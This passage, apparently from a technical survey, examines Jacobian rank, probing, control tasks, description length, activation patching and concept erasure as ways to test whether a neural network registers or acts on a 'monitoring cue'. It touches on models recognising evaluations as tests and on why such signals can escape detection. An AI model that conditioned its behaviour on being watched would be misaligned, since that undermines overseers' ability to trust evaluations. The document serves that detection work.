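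Some researchers avoid the threshold by summarising all the singular values in one number. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses two such measures. The effective rank is e raised to the entropy, in nats, of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For the function above, in centimetres, the effective rank is 1.06 and the stable rank is 1.0001. The second direction adds little to either measure, even though a later layer could restore it in full by multiplying the second output by 100.

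### A cue that leaves the rank unchanged

Now consider a function with a single output,

f(x₁, x₂, m) = x₁ + x₂ · max(0, m − 0.9)

where m is a monitoring cue that ranges from 0 to 1. When m is below 0.9, the Jacobian is the row (1, 0, 0). When m is above 0.9, it is (1, m − 0.9, x₂). The first entry is always 1, so the rank is 1 wherever the derivative exists, which is everywhere except the kink at m = 0.9.

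When the cue m is below 0.9, its direction lies in the null space, and small changes to it don't affect the output. But if x₂ is 5, raising the cue from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the output. At m = 1 the Jacobian is (1, 0.1, 5), so a small change in the cue has five times the effect of an equal change in x₁. The null space is two-dimensional in both cases but contains different directions. A researcher with data only from m below 0.9 would find a zero in the cue's column at every data point.

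Every ReLU network divides its input space into regions, separated by boundaries like the one at 0.9, and computes a different linear function in each. The Jacobian at one input therefore describes only the region around it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) derives bounds on local rank from how densely these regions are packed. It interprets the Jacobian's null space at an input as the dimensions that the network discards near that input, though the network may use them elsewhere.

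### Does rank fall during training?

Patel and Shwartz Ziv proposed local rank as a way to observe the compression that the information bottleneck theory predicts. They trained a three-layer network to predict 2 Gaussian numbers from 100 others, and a four-layer network to classify MNIST digits. Both networks had 200 units per hidden layer. Local rank fell in every layer late in training, and they identify this fall with the compression phase reported in 2017.

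They also offer a theoretical reason to expect low rank. Under certain assumptions, a classifier that keeps training approaches a stationary point of the following problem: find the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. The paper considers the best solution to this problem and proves that at least one layer has a limited local rank:

1. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian up to layer l is a product of matrices that includes the layer's weight matrix W, so its rank can't exceed that of W.
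2. Let F be the square root of the sum of W's squared singular values, and s the largest of them. An earlier theorem limits the average of F/s over the layers (the harmonic mean), so at least one layer must be at or below that limit.
3. At most F²/ε² singular values can exceed ε, because each of them contributes more than ε² to F².

For that layer, the result is

local rank ≤ (2s²/ε²) · (B/√2)^(2K/L) · (L + 1)/L

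where L is the network's depth, and K is the depth of a shallower network that also classifies the data with the required margin and whose weight matrices have F at most B. In very deep networks the limit approaches 2s²/ε². A similar result for regression approaches half of that.

With s = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the limit for a very deep classifier is 200, which does not constrain a layer of 200 units. A threshold of 0.5 would give a limit of 8, but the proof covers only thresholds below some unspecified value. The theorem also concerns one layer of an ideal solution that training may never reach. The experiments, in which rank fell in every layer, are therefore better evidence than the bounds.

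A fall in local rank need not mean a loss of information. If late training only made all of a layer's responses ten times weaker, some singular values would drop below the threshold, but the layer would still distinguish the same inputs. A layer can also lose information without a fall in rank. The function |x|, which two ReLU units can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), has rank 1 everywhere except at zero, but it erases the sign of x.

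Weaker directions can matter to a limited decoder. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* gave random layers in image networks the singular values of the trained weights, but left the directions random. It reports that this tended to lower the share of the layer's input that a linear decoder could reconstruct.

### Gaussian data and the meaning of β

Rank and compression are exactly linked when the input and target are jointly Gaussian. The representation that minimises the bottleneck objective, I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), is then a linear transformation of the input, with noise added. Patel and Shwartz Ziv adapt an earlier theorem to show that the rank of this transformation rises in steps as β increases.

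The test used five input variables, each correlated with one target variable. If all the variables have variance 1, two of the correlations are 0.1 and three are 0.5. When a representation contains only a very noisy copy of an input whose correlation with its target is ρ, each bit of information about the input provides roughly ρ² bits about the target. The copy is worth including only if βρ² is greater than 1, so β must exceed 1/ρ², which is 4 for the three stronger correlations and 100 for the two weaker ones. The best representation therefore has rank 0 when β is below 4, rank 3 when it is between 4 and 100, and rank 5 when it is above 100. The local rank of the trained network rose with β and showed a distinct jump, as the theory predicts.

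The experiments on images are harder to interpret. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, the paper reports that local rank rises and accuracy falls as β increases. In the paper's formula, a higher β puts more weight on predicting the label, which should normally improve accuracy. The training method, the deep variational information bottleneck, usually uses β to weight the compression term instead. That convention would explain the falling accuracy, but rank should then fall too. Perhaps the less compressed networks overfitted, or perhaps the formula and the plots use different conventions. As reported, the image results show that rank varies with β, but they are weak evidence that rank tracks compression.

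### Rank in transformers

Low rank can come from a network's architecture. In a network without skip connections, the Jacobian from input to output is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and a product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. Everett measured effective rank in untrained networks of 48 blocks, built like the feedforward parts of a transformer, and found that it collapsed with depth when there were no skip connections. A skip connection adds the identity matrix to a block's Jacobian, and the identity leaves every direction unchanged. When only every fourth block had a skip connection, the effective rank fell between skips and partly recovered at each one. A low rank in a trained network is therefore evidence about training only if the same network had a higher rank before training.

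Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) make that comparison in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They calculated the Jacobians of every layer in three language models, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and multiplied them to trace small changes from the first layer to the last. They also calculated effective rank, but from squared singular values, which gives weak directions even less weight. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. They describe this as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about eight. The real fall may be larger, because they kept at most 512 directions when multiplying layers, which could have lowered the untrained figure. In two other trained models, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.9 out of 2,560 (Gemma 4 E4B).

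This is good evidence that training concentrates a model's sensitivity in a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts also conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive, but that doesn't follow. One direction with a strength of 140 and 4,095 directions with a strength of 1 would also have an effective rank of 6.7, even though every direction survives. Nikolaou and colleagues searched the same Llama model for collisions and found none, which also counts against the conclusion that so few directions survive.

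The calculation also treats each token as if it were the whole prompt, so it leaves out the effects of other tokens on that token's state. A mention of monitoring early in a prompt can affect the last token's state through attention, so Fernando and Guitchounts' Jacobians can't show whether the model responds to that mention.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) includes the whole prompt but fixes the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates at their values for that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, and its "detached" Jacobian reproduces the model's final state with a relative error of about one in a million. These Jacobians have a low stable rank, which mostly declines with depth.

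However, freezing a gate hides whatever controls it. In the example with the monitoring cue, freezing max(0, m − 0.9) at m = 1 turns the function into x₁ + 0.1x₂. This formula gives the right output for that input, but it no longer contains m, the cue that set the coefficient to 0.1. In a language model, a mention of monitoring could similarly affect which other words the model attends to.

A model can have a low-rank Jacobian J (of its output scores with respect to a layer's state) at each input and still use almost all its directions across many inputs. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) study the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over inputs. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate it at about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304. This estimate is very rough because they inferred it by fitting a curve to four measurements, and the 95% interval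 runs from 545 to 5,130.

The cue example shows how both results can hold. At m = 0 the Jacobian is (1, 0, 0), and at m = 1 it is (1, 0.1, 5) when x₂ is 5 and (1, 0.1, −5) when x₂ is −5. Each of these Jacobians has rank 1, so the average rank is 1. But the three are linearly independent, so the average of JᵀJ has rank 3.

### From counting directions to testing a cue

Rank measures how many directions a layer responds to, but not which ones. If a layer's local rank falls from 50 to 40, those numbers don't show whether the ten lost directions carried background noise or signs of oversight. The null space does identify the directions the layer ignores. To check whether a small change in the cue is one of them, a researcher can represent it as a vector v and calculate Jv. If Jv is zero, the layer doesn't respond to that change at that input.

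In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) use the null space to find sets of inputs that a model treats alike. Their algorithm takes a small step along a null direction, recalculates the Jacobian at the new point, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. An image of an 8 changed visibly along such a path while the classifier still labelled it an 8. The method was less reliable for text. The researchers moved the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of eight sentences in a hate-speech classifier, then converted the results back into words. Some of the new sentences received a different label from the original.

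Text causes this problem because it is discrete. A small step from the embedding of "private" usually leads to a point that represents no word at all, while replacing "private" with "monitored" is a large jump. For a smooth network f, the effect of moving from embedding a to embedding b is

f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ J(a + t(b − a)) (b − a) dt

so it depends on the Jacobian all along the line between the two words. In the cue example, with x₂ = 5, the derivative with respect to m is 0 for the first nine tenths of the way from 0 to 1 and 5 for the last tenth. The total effect is 0.5, although the derivative at the start is 0. Golden acknowledges that inputs only sample the embedding space discretely, and sees this as a reason to worry less about whether the linear description holds nearby. But for anyone asking what would happen if a word were different, the gap between words is the main difficulty.

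First-order estimates can still be useful, but how well they predict the effect of a large change depends on the type of change. Sarkar and Deka compared their estimates with the measured effects of changing 1,000 internal features. The correlation was 0.84 when they patched in other values, but only 0.36 when they set the features to zero.

Averaging Jacobians over many prompts can link directions in a layer to words. The "Jacobian lens" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) averages them over 1,000 prompts to find, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction that most favours that word, now or later in the text. During some safety evaluations, the words it identified in the model's state included "fake" and "fictional". Such words can show that a model represents a test as a test, which cannot be determined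 from a Jacobian's rank.

But failing to find such a direction in the average is weak evidence that the model ignores the cue. In the cue example, if x₂ is 5 half the time and −5 the other half, the average derivative with respect to m is zero even at m = 1, because the effects cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging favours directions whose effects stay the same across contexts and word positions. It also proves that these directions may account for almost none of the variation in a model's states, so a search for the largest variations could miss them.

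A test for one named cue should instead compare pairs of prompts that differ only in that cue. The researcher would measure how far the layer's state moves when the whole cue changes, and how far it moves when other words of similar length and frequency are swapped. Suppose replacing "private" with "monitored" moves the state by 0.01, while the other swaps move it by about 3. The layer would then be unusually insensitive to that cue in those prompts, but a later layer could still amplify the difference, so the researcher would also need to compare the model's outputs.

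## Probing for information a task does not need

A probe tests whether a representation contains one particular fact, such as whether a prompt mentions monitoring. This is narrower than reconstructing the whole input, and it suits facts that change all at once, which the Jacobian captures poorly. Probes have found a lot of information that networks keep but that their task does not need, but they are much worse at showing that information is missing.

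### Training and scoring a probe

1. Run many labelled inputs through the network without changing its weights, and record the representation at a chosen layer and position.
2. Train a small model on some of these representations to predict the labels. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, while a more powerful probe has hidden layers of its own.
3. Score the probe on inputs it hasn't seen.

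The third step is easy to get wrong. If questions about the same photograph appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may just learn to recognise the photograph. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore kept all the questions about each photograph in the same set.

Researchers usually report accuracy, but log loss is easier to interpret because it gives a lower bound on the information in the representation. The gap between that bound and the true amount depends on the probe, as it did with the layer that stored S XOR M.

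Usable information makes this dependence explicit by naming the class of probes. It is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the class isn't too complex, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. For linear regression with inputs, targets and weights of length at most 1, their formula guarantees an error below 0.1 nats, with 95% probability, from about 120,000 examples, however many numbers the layer has. But limiting the weights also prevents the probe from amplifying a faint signal.

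### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

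| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

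The control has to match the shortcut the probe might take. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompt templates, ten of which mention monitoring. A probe could learn to recognise the templates, so the right control gives each template a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position.

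If the shortcut is a known variable, such as prompt length, a researcher can instead measure how much usable information the representation adds beyond that variable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to the random-tag task, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe tested by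 selectivity, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The random-tag score was probably high because the representation identifies each word, so the random tags can be recovered from it too.

These objections are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity alone, but a control still shows whether a shortcut could explain a probe's success. Low selectivity means we can't tell what the probe exploited, as Barez and colleagues put it in their survey. It doesn't show that the property is missing.

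### Untrained networks

A researcher can also randomise the network instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent. Sometimes probes on an untrained network perform close to chance. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, their accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the signal in the trained models came from training.

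A probe can often find information in a network even when training did not put it there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word embeddings with random ones. A probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could use the states of a fully random language model to predict whether film reviews were positive. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number.

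If a probe can predict a review's sentiment from a network with random weights, it may correctly show that the network has kept that information. The words of a review predict its sentiment, and random weights usually preserve the words. But the probe's success does not show that the network learned to recognise sentiment. Comparing a trained network with the untrained one shows whether training made a fact easier or harder to read.

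### Description length

Voita and Titov propose scoring a probe by how much effort it takes to reach its accuracy, as well as by the accuracy itself. In their "online" method, a sender has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the representations:

1. Send the first block of labels without using a probe.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
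3. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

The total number of bits is the description length. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500, and the first block takes 100 bits. If the fact is easy to read from the representation, the probe trained on 100 labels might need 0.2 bits for each label in the second block, and the probe trained on 500 might need 0.1 bits for each label in the third. The total is 100 + 80 + 50 = 230 bits. If the fact is harder to read, the probe trained on 100 labels might need 0.9 bits per label while the probe trained on 500 still needs 0.1, for a total of 510 bits. The final probes are equally good in both cases, but the fact took more data to decode in the second.

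With real data, describing the parts of speech took 192 kilobits using the trained ELMo and 294 using the partly random one, a much clearer difference than their accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7%. The method also separates real tasks from control tasks. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe was *more* accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while description length never did.

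### Simple or powerful probes?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, because every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the answer or the probe learned it, because a probe can only learn what the representation allows.

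They accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network if different sentences always have different representations. It would extract exactly as much information from the representations as from the sentences, so it would measure a property of the language. They call instead for research on how easy information is to extract, but they don't try to define ease. Description length and usable information are two ways to define it.

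One argument for simple probes is that if a linear probe can extract a fact, the network's next layer could extract it just as directly, because that layer also begins with weighted sums. A probe with several hidden layers may perform computation that the network never does. Hewitt and Liang add that simple probes have less capacity to memorise.

I would not expect the dispute to have a single winner, since the two camps measure different things.

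Researchers need a simple probe to test whether information is easy to reach, and the most powerful probe available to test whether it is missing.

### Irrelevant features in two earlier experiments

In 2020, two groups used probes to study what networks do with information their task doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained each image network to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, which varied independently. Linear probes could already decode all three features from untrained networks, and could decode colour perfectly from one layer. Training made the target feature easier to decode and the other two harder, but probes could still decode those two with above-chance accuracy.

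Training also weakened some *relevant* features. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to read in two layers of one network than it had been before training. So a feature becoming harder to read doesn't show that it was useless for the task, since it may only have been redundant.

Another of their tests comes closer to showing a real loss. The input was a string of bits with an easy feature, which a linear probe could read, and a hard one, the XOR of two bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the networks relied mainly on the easy one, although it was less reliable. In those networks, probes could barely read the hard feature, and nonlinear probes with more training data did only slightly better. Yet single input bits remained readable with about 80%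 accuracy. Errors in single bits add up, so a decoder that gets each of two bits right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets their XOR right only 68% of the time.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one of the networks still distinguished past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of examples with mixed tenses.

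Most of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. In a further test, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less information about the letter, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason networks keep irrelevant information.

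### What three vision-language models keep

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on much larger models in 2026. In this study, described earlier, they showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, asked whether one object was present, and probed for the number of others. They also blurred some images or added noise, which tended to change the answer from "yes" to "no". Besides the count, they tried to recover many other facts about the scene, using linear probes on the models' internal states and on the final scores the models assign to every possible next token.

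For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results for the noise and for the object in question were:

| Probe reads | Noise level (error) | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 12% | 33% | 50% |
| Best internal layer | 0.01 | 85% | 100% | 89% |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.78 | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10–13 scores) | 0.10 | 36% | 54% | 65% |
| Top 30–40 scores | 0.08 | 84% | 87% | 73% |
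| Top 500 or so scores | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 87% |

Probes could predict nearly every attribute from the internal states, whether or not the question mentioned it. For the background objects, accuracy on colour, size, material and shape ranged from 56% to 87% across the three models, where guessing gives 50%. The paper describes accuracy as near the ceiling, which is too generous for these objects.

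The two scores for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that affects the answer, but not much of it. Using them reduced the error in predicting the noise level by about a quarter. Predictions of the four background attributes from these scores were exactly 50% accurate in all three models.

Larger sets of scores revealed more information. They also revealed attributes the question hadn't mentioned, though less clearly than those it had. On ordinary photographs, probes predicted whether a person was present when the question was about something else. Their accuracy was 93–94% from the internal states, 50% from the top two scores, and 90–92% from several hundred scores. Many commercial services reveal only the top 20 scores for each reply. Simulating that limit reduced accuracy to 58–62%, still above chance.

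These models don't reduce an image to the answer. The result for "yes" and "no" is narrow because the researchers looked at only those two scores, while the model produces all the others at the same time. Even for those two, the 50% figures show only that a *linear* probe found nothing.

### Why a failed probe shows so little

If a probe predicts a fact about new inputs, and good controls rule out shortcuts, the representation contains information about that fact, though the network may not use it. If the probe fails, we learn only that it could not predict the fact from this layer and position with this training data.

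The token position a probe reads can by itself determine whether the probe finds the information. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict models' final answers to multiple-choice questions from their internal states partway through their written reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens were near chance at every layer, but probes that learned how to weight and pool tokens succeeded. On easier questions, the pooling probes could predict the answer from early in the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. A researcher who had tried only the single-token probes might have concluded that the models hadn't yet settled on an answer.

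Too little data can hide a strong signal. Suppose a state has 4,096 numbers, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Monitoring shifts the state by 1 in some fixed direction, and its absence shifts the state by 1 the opposite way. A linear probe that knew the direction would be right 84% of the time. A real probe has to estimate the direction, for example from the difference between the average monitored state and the average unmonitored one. With n training examples, half of each kind, its accuracy is about

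Φ(m² / √(m² + 4096/n))

where m is the size of the shift, here 1, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

| Training examples | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 84% |

Now suppose the researcher has 100 training examples and 100 test examples. Random guessing gets at least 59 of the 100 test examples right about 4% of the time, so 59 is a reasonable threshold for success. A probe with a true accuracy of 56% reaches that threshold only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher finds no significant evidence of a flag that a better-trained linear probe could read with 84% accuracy.

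Real states vary less evenly than this, so the numbers needed will differ. In the Apple study, probes on the top scores beat chance with as few as 100 examples but kept improving up to about 5,000. Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same problem with powerful probes when they compared BERT, a language model, with a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the fixed vectors do, but the estimate for Turkish was 0.13 bits lower because the probes had limited training data.

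### Strengthening a claim of absence

The first remedy is a better probe and more data. Hermann and Lampinen's claim about the XOR feature is more convincing because they repeated the test with nonlinear probes and a larger training set. Plotting the probe's accuracy against the number of training examples also helps, because if accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the probe needs more examples.

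Probing several layers and positions lowers the chance of missing the information, but it creates false alarms. Testing ten positions in each of 32 layers requires 320 probes, and at the usual 5% threshold about 16 will appear to succeed by chance. A stricter threshold corrects for this, but it makes faint signals easier to miss unless the test set is also larger. A probe that takes many positions as input at once reduces the number of tests, though it has more weights to learn.

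The most informative check is to plant a signal of known strength. The researcher picks a random direction, shifts the recorded states one way for a random half of the prompts and the other way for the rest, and trains the same kind of probe to tell them apart. Repeating this with smaller shifts shows the weakest signal the method can detect. In the example above, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, the probe would detect a shift of 0.3 more than nine times in ten, but a shift of 0.1 only about once in ten. If the probe for monitoring then found nothing, the researcher could reasonably rule out a linear signal of 0.3 or more at that layer and position, for prompts like those tested. A shift of 0.1 could still be present, and a probe using the correct direction would detect it with 54% accuracy on individual prompts.

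This does not show whether the probe can find nonlinear signals, so the researcher should plant some of those too, such as a shift whose direction depends on another feature of the prompt. Where the signal is planted also matters. Ravichander and colleagues planted their letter in the input. If a probe misses a signal planted there, either the network lost it or the probe was too weak. Planting the same kind of signal directly in the network's states tests the probe alone.

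## Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a representation contains a fact, but the fact may have no effect on what the network does. A network's output can also depend on a fact that no probe can find in its last layer.

### Present but unused

In the simplest case, a layer copies the monitoring flag and no later layer uses it. Cases in large models are less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe that uses Gemma-2-9B's internal states to predict whether statements are true, in prompts that tell the model to answer incorrectly. They split each state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a state from a few directions out of a large set (here 16,384). They ranked the features once by how heavily the probe weights them, and again by how much a small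 change in each one shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False".

Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly affected the probe, shifting its reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did.

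The contrast was weaker on statements not used in the ranking, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe ranking also does not account for how active each feature is. When the researchers chose 16 features by activity as well as weight, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. So the probe did read some information that the model uses, but its weights were a poor indicator of which information that was.

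A network can also retain information that doesn't show in its output. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small autoencoders to stop reconstructing one input feature while still reconstructing the others. They measured detection as the chance that a random input with the feature gets a higher output than a random input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After this training, detection averaged 0.505 across 100 models. Restoring a single number, the bias of that output, raised it to 0.815, because the signal had been below the output's threshold.

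These models had a fixed encoder, so training could change only how they read their internal states. When the researchers let the encoder train at the same rate, restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible probes still found traces of the feature.

### Used but absent from the output

Now return to the network that outputs the shape when the flag is on and the colour when it is off:

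| Shape | Colour | Output, flag on | Output, flag off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As before, the output Y alone carries 0 bits about the flag. If the last layer holds only the answer, any probe for the flag will be right 50% of the time, however powerful it is. But flipping the flag changes the output in the two middle rows, which make up half of all inputs.

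The output provides information about the flag once the shape and colour are known. In the middle rows it then identifies the flag, providing 1 bit, and in the other rows it provides no information. The average is the conditional mutual information, I(M;Y|S,C) = 0.5 bits. A probe given the shape, colour and output would identify the flag correctly 75% of the time. Information that variables carry jointly but not individually is called synergistic, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives XOR as the standard example.

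Comparing averages would also miss this dependence. The output is 1 half the time whether the flag is on or off, so monitored and unmonitored systems would look the same overall. To detect the dependence, a researcher would have to compare the outputs with the flag on and off for each input separately.

Conditional information is a better guide than I(M;Y) to whether a network uses part of its input, but it can fail when parts of the input duplicate each other. Suppose that in some dataset, a special header appears on every prompt with the monitoring flag and on no others. One network copies the flag to its output, and another copies the header. Their outputs are identical on this dataset. For both networks, the output carries 1 bit about the flag, but 0 bits once the header is known. Their outputs would differ only on a prompt that has either the flag or the header but not both.

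*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses cases like these to argue that neither kind of mutual information measures influence in general. The paper instead measures how far the joint distribution of the variables moves when an intervention cuts one causal connection. In the header example, cutting the connection from the flag and feeding in random bits gives an influence of 1 bit for the network that copies the flag and 0 for the network that copies the header. The paper also requires a connection's strength to be at least the conditional information given all the other direct causes. Positive conditional information is therefore evidence of influence, but a value of zero doesn't rule influence out.

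### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to compare its outputs on paired inputs that differ only in that cue. This requires no access to the model's internals. Such pairs are hard to write, because adding a sentence about monitoring, for example, also makes a prompt longer and perhaps more formal. Control pairs that add an unrelated sentence of similar length and tone help separate the effect of the cue from these other effects.

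Activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another, can show which parts of the network carry the effect. The result depends on the choice of the second prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) explains this in a study of multiple-choice questions. One kind of pair of prompts changes which letter is correct and another changes the content of the correct answer, so the same patch tests different things depending on the pair. Likewise, if the monitored and unmonitored prompts also differ in topic, a patch between them may transfer the topic.

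Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state, often the average difference between the states produced by two sets of prompts. Researchers have used it to change many traits, including evaluation awareness. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but the model may not normally use that direction to produce that output.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised a stricter test. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the internal representation of that bit at one token but left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from this representation, it should apply the next move to the edited value.

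In one model, the next bit matched that prediction 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer usually changed accordingly, which wouldn't happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards a particular answer. But the test requires a known rule for what should happen next, and nobody has one for how a model should respond to being monitored.

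### Erasing a concept

A fourth approach removes a concept from the network's internal states and checks whether behaviour changes. The main linear method, LEACE, makes the average state the same for inputs with and without the concept, while altering the states as little as possible. No linear probe can then predict the concept better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE.

A nonlinear probe may still succeed. Suppose a state is one number, which is 0 for unmonitored prompts and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for monitored ones. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But squaring the number always reveals whether the prompt was monitored.

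Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to erase information about sycophancy, gender and safety from the internal states of 13 language models. After they applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, a newly trained nonlinear probe still beat guessing by about 18 percentage points on average. Linear methods were enough for sycophancy, while gender was the hardest to remove.

Many nonlinear erasers are incomplete as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that some earlier methods transform the states with fixed nonlinear functions and then erase linearly in the transformed space. A probe that applies further nonlinear functions can still recover the concept. Their method trains an encoder to minimise a general measure of statistical dependence between the states and the concept. But Avitan and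 colleagues note that its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original state. In that case, the output can't be put back into the model, so the method can't test whether the model uses the concept.

MANCE repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each state to reduce the information the probe can recover. It moves states only in directions in which similar natural states vary. After the strongest version, which first applies two simpler erasers, a new probe did no better than guessing on average. Accuracy on a related concept fell by at most 3 points in 37 of 39 settings. These results are for one probe design, and a more powerful probe might recover more.

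The limit on lost accuracy matters because erasure can damage other concepts. Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose two concepts, coding and monitoring, have directions whose cosine is 0.9. Removing everything along the monitoring direction shrinks the contribution of coding to 44% of its length. A slanted projection can remove monitoring and leave coding intact, but Samanta and colleagues prove that it must stretch some states by a factor of at least

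1/√(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine. That is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. If the directions are exactly opposite, no linear map can remove one and keep the other. In their autoencoders with opposite directions, removing one feature more than doubled the error on the other, from 0.020 to 0.046.

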